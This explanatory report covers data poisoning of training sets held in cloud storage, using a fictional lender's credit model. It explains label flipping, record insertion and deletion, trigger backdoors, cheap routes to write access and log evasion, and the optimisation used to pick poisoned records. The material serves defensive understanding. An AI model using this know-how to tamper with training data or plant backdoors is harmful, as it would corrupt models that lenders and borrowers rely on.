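# Data poisoning of training sets held in cloud storage

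## How stored records become a model, and what an attacker can change

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or deleting the records a machine-learning model learns from, in order to alter what the finished model does. A training program derives the model's rules from these records, so a person who can alter the records can alter the rules. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, is based on the same premise. Many organisations keep their training records in cloud storage, which employees and programs access over a network. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists training data among the main uses of its storage service.

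*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines standard terms for attacks on machine learning. It dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Its classes of poisoning draw on *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers published over 15 years.

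A fictional lender holds the records of 100,000 past loans, 8,000 of which ended in default. Its model estimates the chance that a new applicant will default, and the lender approves the application when the estimate is below 15%.

### One loan, from application form to model

One of the 100,000 records begins as an application form from a 34-year-old who earns $41,000 a year and wants $9,000 for a used car. Records like this, made of named fields, are tabular data. Two years later, the borrower stops paying and the collections department marks the loan as a default. That mark is the most important entry in the record. It is the label, the answer that the model has to learn to predict. The fields and the label therefore come from different people, often through different software.

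Once a month a program writes the closed loans into a file and uploads it to cloud storage. Before training, another program reads all the files back, drops duplicates, converts incomes to the same unit and rejects rows with missing entries. It then splits the loans at random into a training set of 80,000, with 6,400 defaults, and a test set of 20,000, with 1,600 defaults. Google's *Datasets*, part of an online course, recommends testing a model on examples it was not trained on, since it can score well on familiar ones just by memorising them.

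The split into training and test sets comes after storage, so an attacker who reaches the stored files also reaches the future test set. If someone alters 500 of the 100,000 records, about 400 end up in the training set and about 100 among the test loans, where they raise the test score of a model that has learned from the other 400.

Training itself is a search for the settings that make the model's predictions least wrong over the whole training set. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual measure of wrongness is log loss, which Google's *Logistic regression* gives in this form (with p for the prediction):

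$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i\log(p_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Here N is the number of training records, y is 1 for a loan that defaulted and 0 for one the borrower repaid, and p is the model's predicted chance of default. Because y is either 1 or 0, only one of the two terms is nonzero for any record. Suppose the model gives the used-car loan a 5% chance of default. The loan did default, so it adds −log(0.05), about 3.0, to the sum. If the borrower had repaid, it would have added −log(0.95), about 0.05. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model and recomputes the loss until the loss stops falling by much. The lender uses gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees. The program builds the trees one after another, each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones.

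The formula calculates the loss the same way whether a label is true or false. Changing the used-car loan from "default" to "repaid" reduces its penalty from 3.0 to 0.05, and training on that loan no longer raises the estimate for similar applicants. For any group of loans that the model cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share recorded as defaulted, so an attacker who changes that share in the files changes the prediction.

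### Buckets, identities and permissions

The lender's monthly files sit in object storage, which keeps each file as a separate object in a named container. *What is Amazon S3?*, AWS's guide to one such service, calls the container a bucket and defines an object as a file plus data describing it, such as the date it was last changed. Each object's name is unique within its bucket. Buckets are private unless the owner grants access.

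A cloud storage service checks a request for a private file in two ways. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation establishes what that identity may do. The identity can belong to a person or to a program, such as the one that runs the lender's monthly upload. AWS tells developers that valid credentials are not enough, because the owner of the account or bucket must also have granted permission. Write access is permission to add, replace or delete stored objects. An attacker may get it by stealing credentials, through the owner's mistake, or by already working for the owner.

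Users of Google Cloud's storage service cannot edit a stored file in place or append a line to it, as they could on an office hard disk. To correct one income, a user must upload a complete new file under the old name. Readers get the old version until the upload finishes and the new version from then on. The service also does not distinguish loans, fields or labels within a file, so anyone with permission to replace the July file can change every row in it.

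### The four changes open to an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues describe data poisoning as controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. They do not mention deletion, which is a problem for cloud storage because write access can include the power to delete. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence against attackers who insert or delete a limited number of records. Those two operations cover every other change too, since altering a record amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one.

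Distinguishing four kinds of change is more practical for the lender, because each affects the totals differently. The table shows the effect of applying each change to 100 records in a set of 100,000 loans with 8,000 defaults.

| Change | Example | Loans on file | Defaults on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a record | Add fictitious loans with the label "repaid" | 100,100 | 8,000 |
| Alter a field | Raise the income on existing loans | 100,000 | 8,000 |
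| Alter a label | Turn "default" into "repaid" | 100,000 | 7,900 |
| Delete a record | Remove loans that defaulted | 99,900 | 7,900 |

A clerk who compares totals with the accounts would notice three of these changes but miss the altered incomes. An attacker can also hide the others by combining changes, for instance by deleting 100 genuine repaid loans and inserting 100 false ones.

Researchers usually assume attackers have less freedom than this. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) distinguishes between attackers who can change only the labels, only the other fields, or both. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) separates an attacker who must keep each alteration within fixed bounds from one who may replace a given number of records with arbitrary new ones. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack clean-label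 poisoning when the attacker cannot control the labels, so every planted record carries a label that looks correct.

All of these restrictions have a counterpart at the lender. A borrower who takes out loans to influence later training chooses what goes on the form, but the lender's staff record the outcome. A dishonest employee in collections controls labels and little else. Someone with write access to the monthly files has neither limit, so experiments on restricted attackers may understate what that person could do. However, if the lender discovers the tampering, it may discard the whole training set. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* points out that an attacker has to weigh success against cost and the risk of detection.

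Attackers also differ in what they know. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the model's design and its internal values at every step of training. NIST calls this a white-box attack. The assumption is very strong and is used to test a system against the worst case. An intruder in the lender's bucket would more likely see the loans but not know how the lender configures its trees, which puts the attack in the range that Vassilev and colleagues call gray-box.

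### Distortion and backdoors

An attacker can use the same four changes for two ends. One is distortion, which shifts the model's decisions on ordinary applications. A competitor might want to make the lender's estimates useless for all applicants, which Vassilev and colleagues class as availability poisoning. A fraud ring might want the estimates for only a few particular applicants to fall below the 15% line, which they class as targeted poisoning. In both cases, the attacker needs no special signal later, because the damage is done once the lender has trained the model on the altered records.

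A backdoor is a learned rule that gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and leaves other outputs normal. The trigger could be a rare combination of loan purpose and amount that the attacker has planted in a number of records labeled "repaid". Honest applicants almost never submit this combination, so the model appears to the lender to work as before. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. Controlling the later input is a real obstacle for many systems, but a lender accepts applications from the public, so the attacker only has to fill in a form.

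### Attacks and accidents that resemble poisoning

An applicant who overstates their income to get a loan is deceiving a finished model, which NIST calls evasion. The lie doesn't change the model's rules, and an employee can stop it by checking the payslip. A poisoned model has learned the wrong rules, so it can give the wrong answer even when the application is truthful.

Tampering directly with a trained model is a separate attack called model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's internal values (its weights, in a neural network). At the lender, the attacker could overwrite the file that holds the finished trees, which may well be in the same cloud account as the loan records. The distinction matters for repair, because training a new model on sound records undoes the tampering, while retraining on poisoned records reproduces the fault.

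Honest mistakes are hard to tell apart from poisoning, because the training program computes the same result from a wrong record whether someone mistyped it or sabotaged it. NSA and its partners warn that unintentional errors and duplicate records can also harm a model. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that no adversary caused from their taxonomy, so intent is what distinguishes poisoning from error. Evidence of intent has to come from access logs and from people.

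Data also changes without an attack. When incomes rise or a recession arrives, new applicants stop resembling the old ones, which is called data drift. The NSA guidance offers the rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift, while abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attacker. This rule is weak because drift can also be abrupt, and the same guidance lists a switch from miles to kilometres somewhere upstream as one cause. An attacker can also add a backdoor without visibly changing ordinary decisions.

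### Poisoning rate, attack success rate and clean accuracy

Three figures measure how much an attacker changed and what effect the changes had. Suppose an attacker alters 400 of the lender's 80,000 training records to plant a backdoor but cannot access the 20,000 test loans.

The poisoning rate is the share of training records that are poisoned, here 400 out of 80,000, or 0.5%. Inserting records also increases the total, so adding 400 poisoned records would give a rate of 400 out of 80,400.

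Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that carry no trigger. A decision counts as correct when the model approves a loan that the borrower repaid or refuses one that defaulted. If the poisoned model got 17,400 of the 20,000 test loans right (87.0%) and a model trained on the untouched records got 17,420 right (87.1%), the lender would see no cause for alarm.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Suppose the poisoned model refuses 2,000 of the test loans. If testers add the trigger to each of these and run them again, and the model approves 1,800, the attack success rate is 90%.

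Accuracy can be misleading for a lender's model. A model that approved every application would be right about all 18,400 repaid test loans and score 92%, higher than the 87% above, but it would be useless for judging risk. The attack success rate also depends on which inputs are tested. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) counts only triggered test items whose true class differs from the attacker's target. For loans, those would be the 1,600 defaults, but the model would have approved many of them without a trigger, because many borrowers who default looked sound when they applied. Testing the trigger only on applications the model refuses without it avoids crediting the backdoor with those approvals.

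Khan and Abusager's experiment shows how far the measures can diverge. They trained three simple kinds of model on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits or of clothing and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. When they replaced labels at random, accuracy fell noticeably in some models; logistic regression on the digits went from 90.1% to 83.0% at the highest rate. The random forest, which like the lender's model consists of many decision trees, withstood the label errors best and never lost more than 0.75 percentage points. They then planted a backdoor by stamping a small white square in the corner of the chosen images and giving them all the same label. The attack success rate was at least 96.7% in every case, and for the random forest on digits it was 100% at all three rates, with clean accuracy almost unchanged.

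These results are for images, and the lowest rate tested is ten times the rate in the lender's example. A loan record also has no equivalent of the empty corner of an image where an attacker can put a white square. The percentages therefore do not carry over to credit scoring, but the warning about relying on clean accuracy still applies.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) criticises averaging attack success over randomly selected test cases, because some targets are much harder to shift than others. The paper deals with attacks that use no trigger, but the same caution applies to the lender's 90%. The model might approve nearly every triggered applicant whose estimated risk was 16% and far fewer of those at 60%, so a fraudster submitting one application can't judge its chance of approval from the average alone.

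## How someone gains the power to change a training set

Owners of cloud storage sometimes grant write access by mistake. In July 2020 a Microsoft employee working on open-source AI posted a link on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, that let visitors download image-recognition models from a cloud storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link also gave access to the rest of the account, including 38 terabytes of private files. It carried "full control" permissions, so anyone who had it could overwrite and delete files as well as read them.

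The link was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021, but an update the next day extended it to 6 October 2051. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the link to Microsoft on 22 June 2023. Microsoft disabled it two days later, and Wiz published its findings that September.

Microsoft calls this kind of link a shared access signature. It is a web address with a built-in permission, which the storage service accepts in place of a login. The creator chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has no record that a link like this one exists, because the creator's own browser signs it with the account's secret key. The account still looks private to an administrator. Uses of the link are logged only if the owner has turned on logging. To cancel the link, the owner has to replace the key, which also cancels every other link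 signed with it. Wiz has a commercial interest in the problem, but Microsoft had also warned in its catalogue of threats to storage services that such links are unmonitored and hard to revoke.

The danger to training data is less clear. Wiz says in its summary that the researchers were publishing training data, but the details it gives concern finished models, and it worried that someone could hide malicious code in the model files. That would be model tampering, not data poisoning, although the same permission would have covered any training records in the account. Microsoft (2023) reported that the private files included backups of two former employees' computers and some internal messages, but no customer data. Its scanner had already detected the link, but Microsoft had wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive. Neither company reported any sign that an outsider had changed a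 file.

### Storage open to the public

A bucket's owner can open it to everyone, for example to serve the images on a website. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage threat model report*, updated in May 2026, describes how this goes wrong when an employee gives all internet users a role such as Storage Object Viewer, which only allows viewing. A stranger could then copy the lender's July file, with its borrowers' incomes and defaults, but could not change any rows. The public could change the file only if the lender also gave them permission to create or delete objects.

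Read access can still help an attacker prepare. Someone who has seen the July file knows its columns and the usual range of incomes, and can invent loan records that resemble the real ones. They then need another way to get those records into the bucket.

Counts of open storage mostly measure public read access. Paganini (2026), in *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required*, reports a survey by Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software. Using data captured in March 2026, the company counted 535,480 buckets whose contents anyone could list. Mysterium VPN says the files included 985,645 ending in .sql, which are usually copies of databases. A file's name does not show whether a model is trained on it, and permission to list a bucket does not include permission to write to it.

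Some open storage holds training data. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that Charan Akiri, a security engineer at Reddit, found exposed training sets and sometimes the raw data behind them. In April 2024, Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* reported that the security company UpGuard had found data belonging to Veritone, an AI company, open on Microsoft's government cloud. Axios warned that malicious actors could now also change exposed training data. They would need write permission, which an open database does not necessarily give.

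Tenable (2025), which sells software for finding security weaknesses, studied the training buckets of organisations that use Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service for building applications on generative AI models. In 14% of these organisations, at least one training bucket did not explicitly block public access, and 5% had at least one "overly permissive" bucket.

Amazon's Block Public Access setting overrides a mistaken decision to open a bucket. Without it, a bucket is still private until someone makes that mistake, so the 14% may include organisations whose buckets were never open. The 5% is more relevant to poisoning, but Tenable warned that attackers could either modify or steal data in such buckets, and the percentage does not separate the two risks. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) quotes the full report as limiting the 14% to organisations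 that had set up Bedrock training buckets. The data came from systems that Tenable's products scanned between December 2022 and November 2024, so the sample may not be typical.

Anonymous visitors leave little trace. Google Cloud always logs administrative actions, so the lender could find out who made the bucket public. But Google Cloud logs reads and writes of stored objects only if the customer turns that on. Even then, the log has no account name for a visitor who never logged in.

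### Leaked keys and access links

A leaked key gives whoever finds it the same powers as its rightful holder. Microsoft's October 2025 report on threats to Blob Storage, its object storage service, describes storage account keys as particularly risky when they grant full power to read, write and delete. A signed link can grant much narrower access. Google's version can let its holder read or write a single object until the link expires. If a lender emails an auditor a read-only link to a file in its training set and the email leaks, whoever finds the link can read the borrowers' data but can't use the link to change the training set.

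Attackers can find access keys in many places. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes tests in which an IBM team attacked clients' machine-learning systems with the clients' permission. The team's usual sources of credentials included shared drives, internal wikis, employees' computers and public code repositories. In one scenario, the attackers got into the company through a phishing message, reached a data scientist's computer and found a password stored as plain text in a notebook, a document that combines code with its results. The password gave them access to the server the company used to track its models.

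Credentials also leak on a large scale. Researchers at Truffle Security found 11,908 working keys and passwords in a web archive used to train AI models, according to Tech.co's *Amazon and MailChimp Login Details Found in AI Training Data*. Tenable (2025) found that 54% of organisations using one AWS service for running software had left at least one secret in its configuration. These figures cover credentials of every kind, most of which may have nothing to do with training data.

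In Hawkins's tests, attackers could copy a model from SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models, with only read permission for the service and its storage. They also needed write permission for the storage to replace the model with a doctored one. The tests concerned models, but the same permissions apply to training records in the same kind of bucket.

Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528*, published in April 2025, describes another Microsoft link that let its holder read, write, delete and list files. The files were software downloads, not training data. Trend Micro's researchers made no unauthorised changes to other people's data, as the rules for such work require. Such disclosures can therefore establish that a link gave write access, but not what effect tampering would have had on a model.

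Requests that a thief makes with a valid key look like the owner's. If the lender's logging is on, the log records each one as a permitted request from a known identity, and the only clue may be an unfamiliar location or an odd hour. Microsoft warns in its report that an intruder may also switch off the logging.

### Service accounts with too many permissions

The lender's upload program runs under an identity that Google calls a service account. This account only needs permission to add one file a month to one bucket, but an engineer in a hurry might give it control of every bucket in the company. Anyone who then took over the program, or the computer it runs on, could change the loan records and the finished model.

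A person can also gain write access without being on the bucket's list of permitted users. Google Cloud's threat report gives the example of an employee who is allowed to run software under a service account and so gets all of that account's permissions. Another employee may be able to edit the bucket's access policy and add their own name. The lender could check the list, find only the upload program on it, and overlook several people who can replace the July file.

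Tenable's surveys suggest that excessive permissions are common. In 2025 the company found that 77% of organisations had notebooks in Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning service, running under a default account with more permissions than it should have. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 18% of organisations had overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services could assume. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can assume when needed. Of the roles for SageMaker, 73% were inactive, so an attacker could use one without disrupting anyone's work. The report's AI findings draw on data from April to December 2025, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Tenable warns of widening AI exposure gap in cloud* (2026). Tenable sells a product that finds and removes such roles, and its headline figures do not show how many of the roles would let someone alter a training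 set.

When an attacker acts through a service account, the log records the program rather than the person. At the lender, replacing a loan file would look like routine work by the upload program. If the program normally runs on the first of the month, only someone who knew the schedule and read the log would find a replacement on the fourteenth suspicious.

### Insiders

Some people already have write access because their job requires it. For example, the engineer who corrects errors in the lender's monthly files can insert, alter or delete any loan record. An analyst who can only read the files could sell the borrowers' details but could not poison the model. The NSA and its partners tell organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment they take it in.

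A dishonest employee in collections can change the training set without access to the bucket by marking an unpaid loan "repaid" in the collections software. The upload program then copies the false label into storage with the month's other loans, and nothing in the storage log looks unusual. To find the change, an investigator would have to look in the collections software or compare the label with the bank statements, which would show that the money never arrived.

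Contractors and suppliers with accounts in the company's cloud also count as insiders here. In Tenable's 2026 survey, 53% of organisations had given outside parties accounts that could take on highly risky permissions. In 14%, such accounts had access to more than three quarters of the organisation's cloud resources. An attacker who breaks into one of these suppliers gets the same access.

### Pipelines that trust whatever arrives in a folder

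Suppose a car dealer arranges loans for the lender and sends the paperwork to an incoming folder. Every night, a program copies the new files from that folder into the training bucket. The dealer's login can only add files to the incoming folder, so it can't read the other loans or replace the July file. But it can still be used to insert records into the training set, because the copying program can write to the bucket and doesn't check what it copies. This makes the dealer's login more useful to a poisoner than one that can read everything but write nothing.

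Many companies run programs that automatically copy and transform stored files. Microsoft's report on Blob Storage describes how an attacker who can change the source files may influence all later processing. Azure can also automatically copy each new file from one container to another, so an intruder who controls the first container could send files to the second, which other people trust.

An attacker can also exploit the way a training program usually requests a file by name and receives the current version. Google Cloud warns that in a bucket that keeps old versions, an attacker can delete the newest one so that an older one takes its place. If the lender had corrected 300 wrong labels in the July file, the attacker could bring the errors back this way without writing any false records.

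Google's Agentspace used predictable names for the buckets in which it temporarily held customers' data during an import. Bucket names on Google's cloud are unique across all customers, so an attacker who guessed a name could create the bucket before the customer first used the service. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes the flaw as an information leak, rates it as critical, and says that all versions after 12 December 2025 are protected. In principle, the owner of such a bucket might also be able to change files before the import finished, but the entry mentions neither that possibility nor any actual attack.

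With these routes, the training bucket's log records the copying program, while the incoming folder's log, if there is one, records the dealer. To trace a false loan record to its source, the lender needs both logs and the original file, which many pipelines delete after copying.

### Data from upstream suppliers

The lender may buy part of its data, such as credit histories, from an outside agency. A dishonest employee at the agency, or an intruder there, can alter the fields that the agency supplies to the training set, but not the lender's own record of who repaid. The altered histories arrive in a normal delivery, and the lender's log shows only its own program saving the file. The agency may have a log of the change, but the lender can't read it without the agency's help.

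The NSA and its partners point out that bad data from a supplier can spread further when developers use one model as the basis for another. Suppliers can also pass on models directly. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead AI coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Some upstream attacks require no break-in anywhere. The joint guidance from NSA and its partners describes two, based on research from 2023.

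**Split-view poisoning** exploits datasets that consist largely of web addresses. The curators of a large image collection such as LAION-2B or COYO-700M publish a list of links, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the websites' owners later stop paying for their domain names. An attacker can buy an expired name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The curators saw the original pictures, but developers who download the collection after the change get the attacker's. According to estimates in the guidance, about $1,000 would often buy control of enough addresses for effective poisoning, and as little as $60 could be enough for COYO-700M.

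The buyer of a domain controls only the content at its addresses. They cannot edit the curators' list or access the developer's storage, and they don't need to read the rest of the collection or the finished model. The domain registrar has a record of the purchase. The developer sees an ordinary download, unless the curators published hashes that reveal the changed content.

In **frontrunning poisoning**, an attacker alters content shortly before it is copied into a dataset. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a snapshot of its articles twice a month, at known times, and AI developers can download it. Anyone can edit most articles, and other editors usually correct vandalism, but a false edit made just before the snapshot may be copied before anyone notices. Correcting the live article afterwards does not change the copy. According to the guidance, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia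 this way.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, including an attacker, and its edit history publicly records each change. The developer's own logs are again no help. The 6.5% figure estimates how much text an attacker could get into a snapshot, just as the dollar figures estimate the price of control over images. It doesn't measure how a model would behave after training on the edits.

According to the guidance, both techniques are practical threats to developers who collect data from the web, because they are cheap and need little skill. Neither would affect a lender that trains its model only on its own loan records.

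### Exposure and proven poisoning

Microsoft's October 2025 report says that Blob Storage often holds training sets and that attackers "may exploit it for data poisoning" by adding mislabeled or malicious samples, but it names no case of this happening. PYMNTS's *Anthropic*, an article on poisoned data in finance, cites Microsoft's security blog but presents the threat as already happening, telling readers that "attackers are exploiting" badly configured Blob Storage to alter or insert training data. Threat catalogues routinely include attacks that nobody has yet seen, as Microsoft's earlier catalogue for storage services acknowledges.

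In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that poisoning is no longer hypothetical and presents four cases. In the first, which is the clearest example of outsiders changing a deployed system, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay changed its behaviour in 2016 by talking to it. The second, from 2023, concerns the weaknesses of Wikipedia and LAION. The third is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places material in open sources where AI developers may later collect it. The fourth is a 2018 study on models that work out doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. None of the four involves an intruder altering a private training set in cloud storage.

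Criminals have used stolen write access against targets other than training sets, such as code and the developers who use it. On 5 June 2026, an attacker used a compromised contributor account to add malicious files to a Microsoft code repository on GitHub, according to the security vendor StepSecurity. The files would run code when a developer opened the project in certain programming tools. The same account had been involved in an earlier attack, in which someone used a stolen publishing token to upload a malicious software package. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within two minutes.

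TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who openly hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting the data they learn from. Their stated aim is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that they have damaged a model.

A brief search of public sources in December 2026 found no confirmed case in which someone maliciously changed a stored training set and investigators measured the effect on a model. A longer search might find one, and some victims may not have noticed or may have kept quiet. To confirm a case, investigators would need a record of the change, evidence of who made it and why, and a clean copy of the data to train a second model for comparison. A lender that found false loan records in last year's files could supply none of these if object logging had been off and it had kept no older copies.

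## How altered records shift a model's decisions

Suppose that 2,000 of the lender's 100,000 past borrowers were under 25 and wanted the money for a motorcycle, and that 400 of them defaulted. A model that can identify this group estimates a 20% risk of default for similar applicants, so the lender refuses them because its cut-off is 15%. An intruder with write access to the loan files then changes 120 of the 400 labels from "default" to "repaid", leaving 280 recorded defaults, or 14%. After the next training run, the model's estimate for similar applicants falls to 14% and the lender approves them all.

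The estimate changes with the labels because log loss is lowest when the prediction p for a group equals its recorded default rate, k/n, where k is the number of recorded defaults and n is the number of loans. The intruder has reduced k from 400 to 280, so the best-fitting prediction falls from 20% to 14%.

Only 0.12% of the records have changed, and the default rate across all loans has fallen from 8.00% to 7.88%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes the same possible attack, in which someone inverts the default labels of selected past borrowers so that a credit model approves risky loans.

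Relabeling is the cheapest way to get this group under the line, as the table shows.

| Change | Fewest records needed | Group afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel defaults as repaid | 101 | 299 defaults in 2,000 loans |
| Delete defaults | 118 | 282 defaults in 1,882 loans |
| Insert false repaid loans | 667 | 400 defaults in 2,667 loans |

Altering a field can have the same effect on a group's default rate as deleting records. If the intruder changes the loan purpose on 118 of the defaulted loans, those loans no longer count toward the group's default rate, but they raise the rate of another group.

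Changing only 101 labels might not be enough, because the lender splits its loans at random, and chance alone moves the group's default rate in the training set by about 0.4 percentage points either way. The 120 changes leave a margin for this variation. Their effect also depends on the model making a separate prediction for the group. If the trees group these 2,000 loans with 8,000 others, the same 120 false labels lower the shared estimate by only 1.2 percentage points.

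### A problem with two levels

An attacker with a limited number of records has to choose them before training, while working out what training will make of them. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, wrote this down as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

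The right-hand part is ordinary training, which looks for the settings θ that minimize the loss L over the genuine records D_tr and the poisoned records D_p together. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses D_p to maximize the resulting model's error W on D′, a separate set of unpoisoned records.

The choice of W determines what kind of damage the attacker does. A competitor who wants to ruin the lender's model would measure W over all applicants, while a fraud ring would measure it only over the applicants it plans to send.

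In the motorcycle example, the formula p = k/n solves the inner problem, so the attacker only needs to divide. Most models have no such formula, so the attacker has to retrain the model, or approximate the result of retraining, after every trial change. On house-price data, Jagielski and colleagues' optimised attack took up to seven minutes. A cruder method based on the data's overall statistics took about a tenth of a second but usually did less damage.

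An attacker can shift a model's decisions without seeing the real training set. When researchers prepared the cruder attack on similar data and then used it on the real model, the error was within 11.4% of the original attack's. Keeping the loan files secret would therefore give the lender little protection against an attacker who can add records to them and has similar loan data to practise on.

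### Why some records count for more

Retraining a model once for every record would show exactly how much each one matters, but it is far too slow. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from statistics:

$$I(z, z_{test}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{test}, \theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

In this formula, z is a training record and z_test is a case whose prediction matters to the attacker. The first factor measures how strongly the prediction for z_test depends on the model's parameters. H measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises when those parameters move from their trained values, and the last factor measures how strongly training on z shifts them. The result, I, is the rate at which the loss on z_test changes as z gets more weight. Removing z from a training set of n records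 changes that loss by roughly −I/n.

In logistic regression, a record with fields x, label y and prediction p contributes (p − y)x to the gradient of the loss. If the model gave a borrower a 5% risk of default, the size of p − y is 0.95 if the borrower defaulted and 0.05 if they repaid. Surprising records therefore affect the model more, which is why Koh and Liang warn that outliers can dominate a model.

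Relabeling a loan changes y by one, so it changes the pull by exactly x, whatever the model predicted. The effect of a false label on an applicant depends on how closely the relabeled loan resembles the application and on how many other loans also resemble it. One false label among the 2,000 motorcycle loans moves the group's estimate by 0.05 percentage points, while in a group of 50 borrowers it would move the estimate by 2 points.

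Koh and Liang showed how a few unusual records can affect a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. Of the 24 children in the data, 3 had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the 21 who had not, which left 4 children in a training set of about 20,000 patients. All the labels were still true, but the deletion caused the new model to misjudge many children in the test set. For one of these errors, picked at random, each of the 4 children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

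Small changes to a record's values can also shift a model's decisions. In the same paper, Koh and Liang altered training photographs of dogs and fish too slightly for anyone to see and left the labels alone. They attacked each of 591 test pictures separately, and for 335 of them, altering one of the 1,800 training photographs was enough to reverse the model's answer. They retrained only the final layer of the network, and expected the attack to become harder as training sets grow.

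The formula requires a loss that changes smoothly, but a decision tree's estimate can jump when a split moves. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) avoided this problem by holding the structure of the trees fixed. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, compared several methods on 22 datasets. One matched or beat earlier work and ran about 10,000 times faster. The lender could use such a method to find the loans behind a suspicious approval, and an attacker could use it to choose which loans to alter. The result would be an approximation in both cases, and Koh and Liang left open how accurate it is when a group of records changes at once.

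### Damage to the whole model

In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues tested attacks meant to worsen the predictions of linear regression models in general. These models predict a number instead of a yes or no. The researchers used 1,400 records from each of three datasets: warfarin doses, house prices, and loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. For the loans, the model predicted the interest rate. The records the attacker inserted made up between 4% and 20% of the training set.

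In the worst case, poisoning raised the average squared error to about 156 times that of the clean model. With 20% of the records poisoned, the warfarin dose recommended by one type of model changed by at least 139% for half the patients. With 8% poisoned, the change was still about 75%.

The loan model changed much less. With 20% poisoning, its squared error was 0.027 under an older attack and 0.038 under the best new one. The researchers suggest that a straight line never fitted the loan data well, so the error was already high and false records could not differ as much from genuine ones. This should not reassure lenders much, because a model that fits poorly is inaccurate even without poisoning.

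An attacker would have to alter 16,000 loans to control 20% of the lender's training set, whereas relabeling the 120 motorcycle loans alters only about 96 records in that set. *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, a Help Net Security article, reports a similar gap in an experiment on invented online orders. The experimenters needed 100 planted orders to damage their two models generally, cutting the accuracy of one from 91.5% to 56%. To force a specific wrong prediction, they needed only 21 orders for one model and 12 for the other. In their scenario, a customer can change a label without touching the store's files by paying for an order late, which switches its status from fraudulent to legitimate.

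### Damage to one group

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks that fall between ruining a whole model and misleading it about one known case. The attacker picks a group of similar people and tries to make the model wrong about all of them, including people who are not yet in any dataset. A good attack raises the error rate a lot inside the group, which the researchers measured as target damage, and only a little outside it, which they measured as collateral damage.

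One test used UCI Adult, a public table of 48,843 people, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could not see or change the existing training records. They could only add new ones, which they made by mislabeling records from similar data. The researchers sorted the population into 100 clusters and trained a small neural network on the poisoned data.

Planting two records for every genuine member of a cluster, or about 45 records per cluster, raised the error rate in the five worst-hit clusters by an average of 36.7 percentage points. In the worst cluster, 48 planted records raised the error rate by 66.7 points. Collateral damage averaged 1.4 points, measured with one planted record per genuine member. When the researchers chose groups by education, race and sex instead, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

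The averages cover only the worst-affected groups, and even at the highest rate the model still got some members of every group right. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirmed that groups in the same data differ widely in how easily an attacker can poison them, even with stronger attacks. One likely reason is that some groups start closer to the cut-off than others. The lender's motorcycle group started at 20%, only 5 points above the cut-off, so one false label for every 17 members was enough to move it below.

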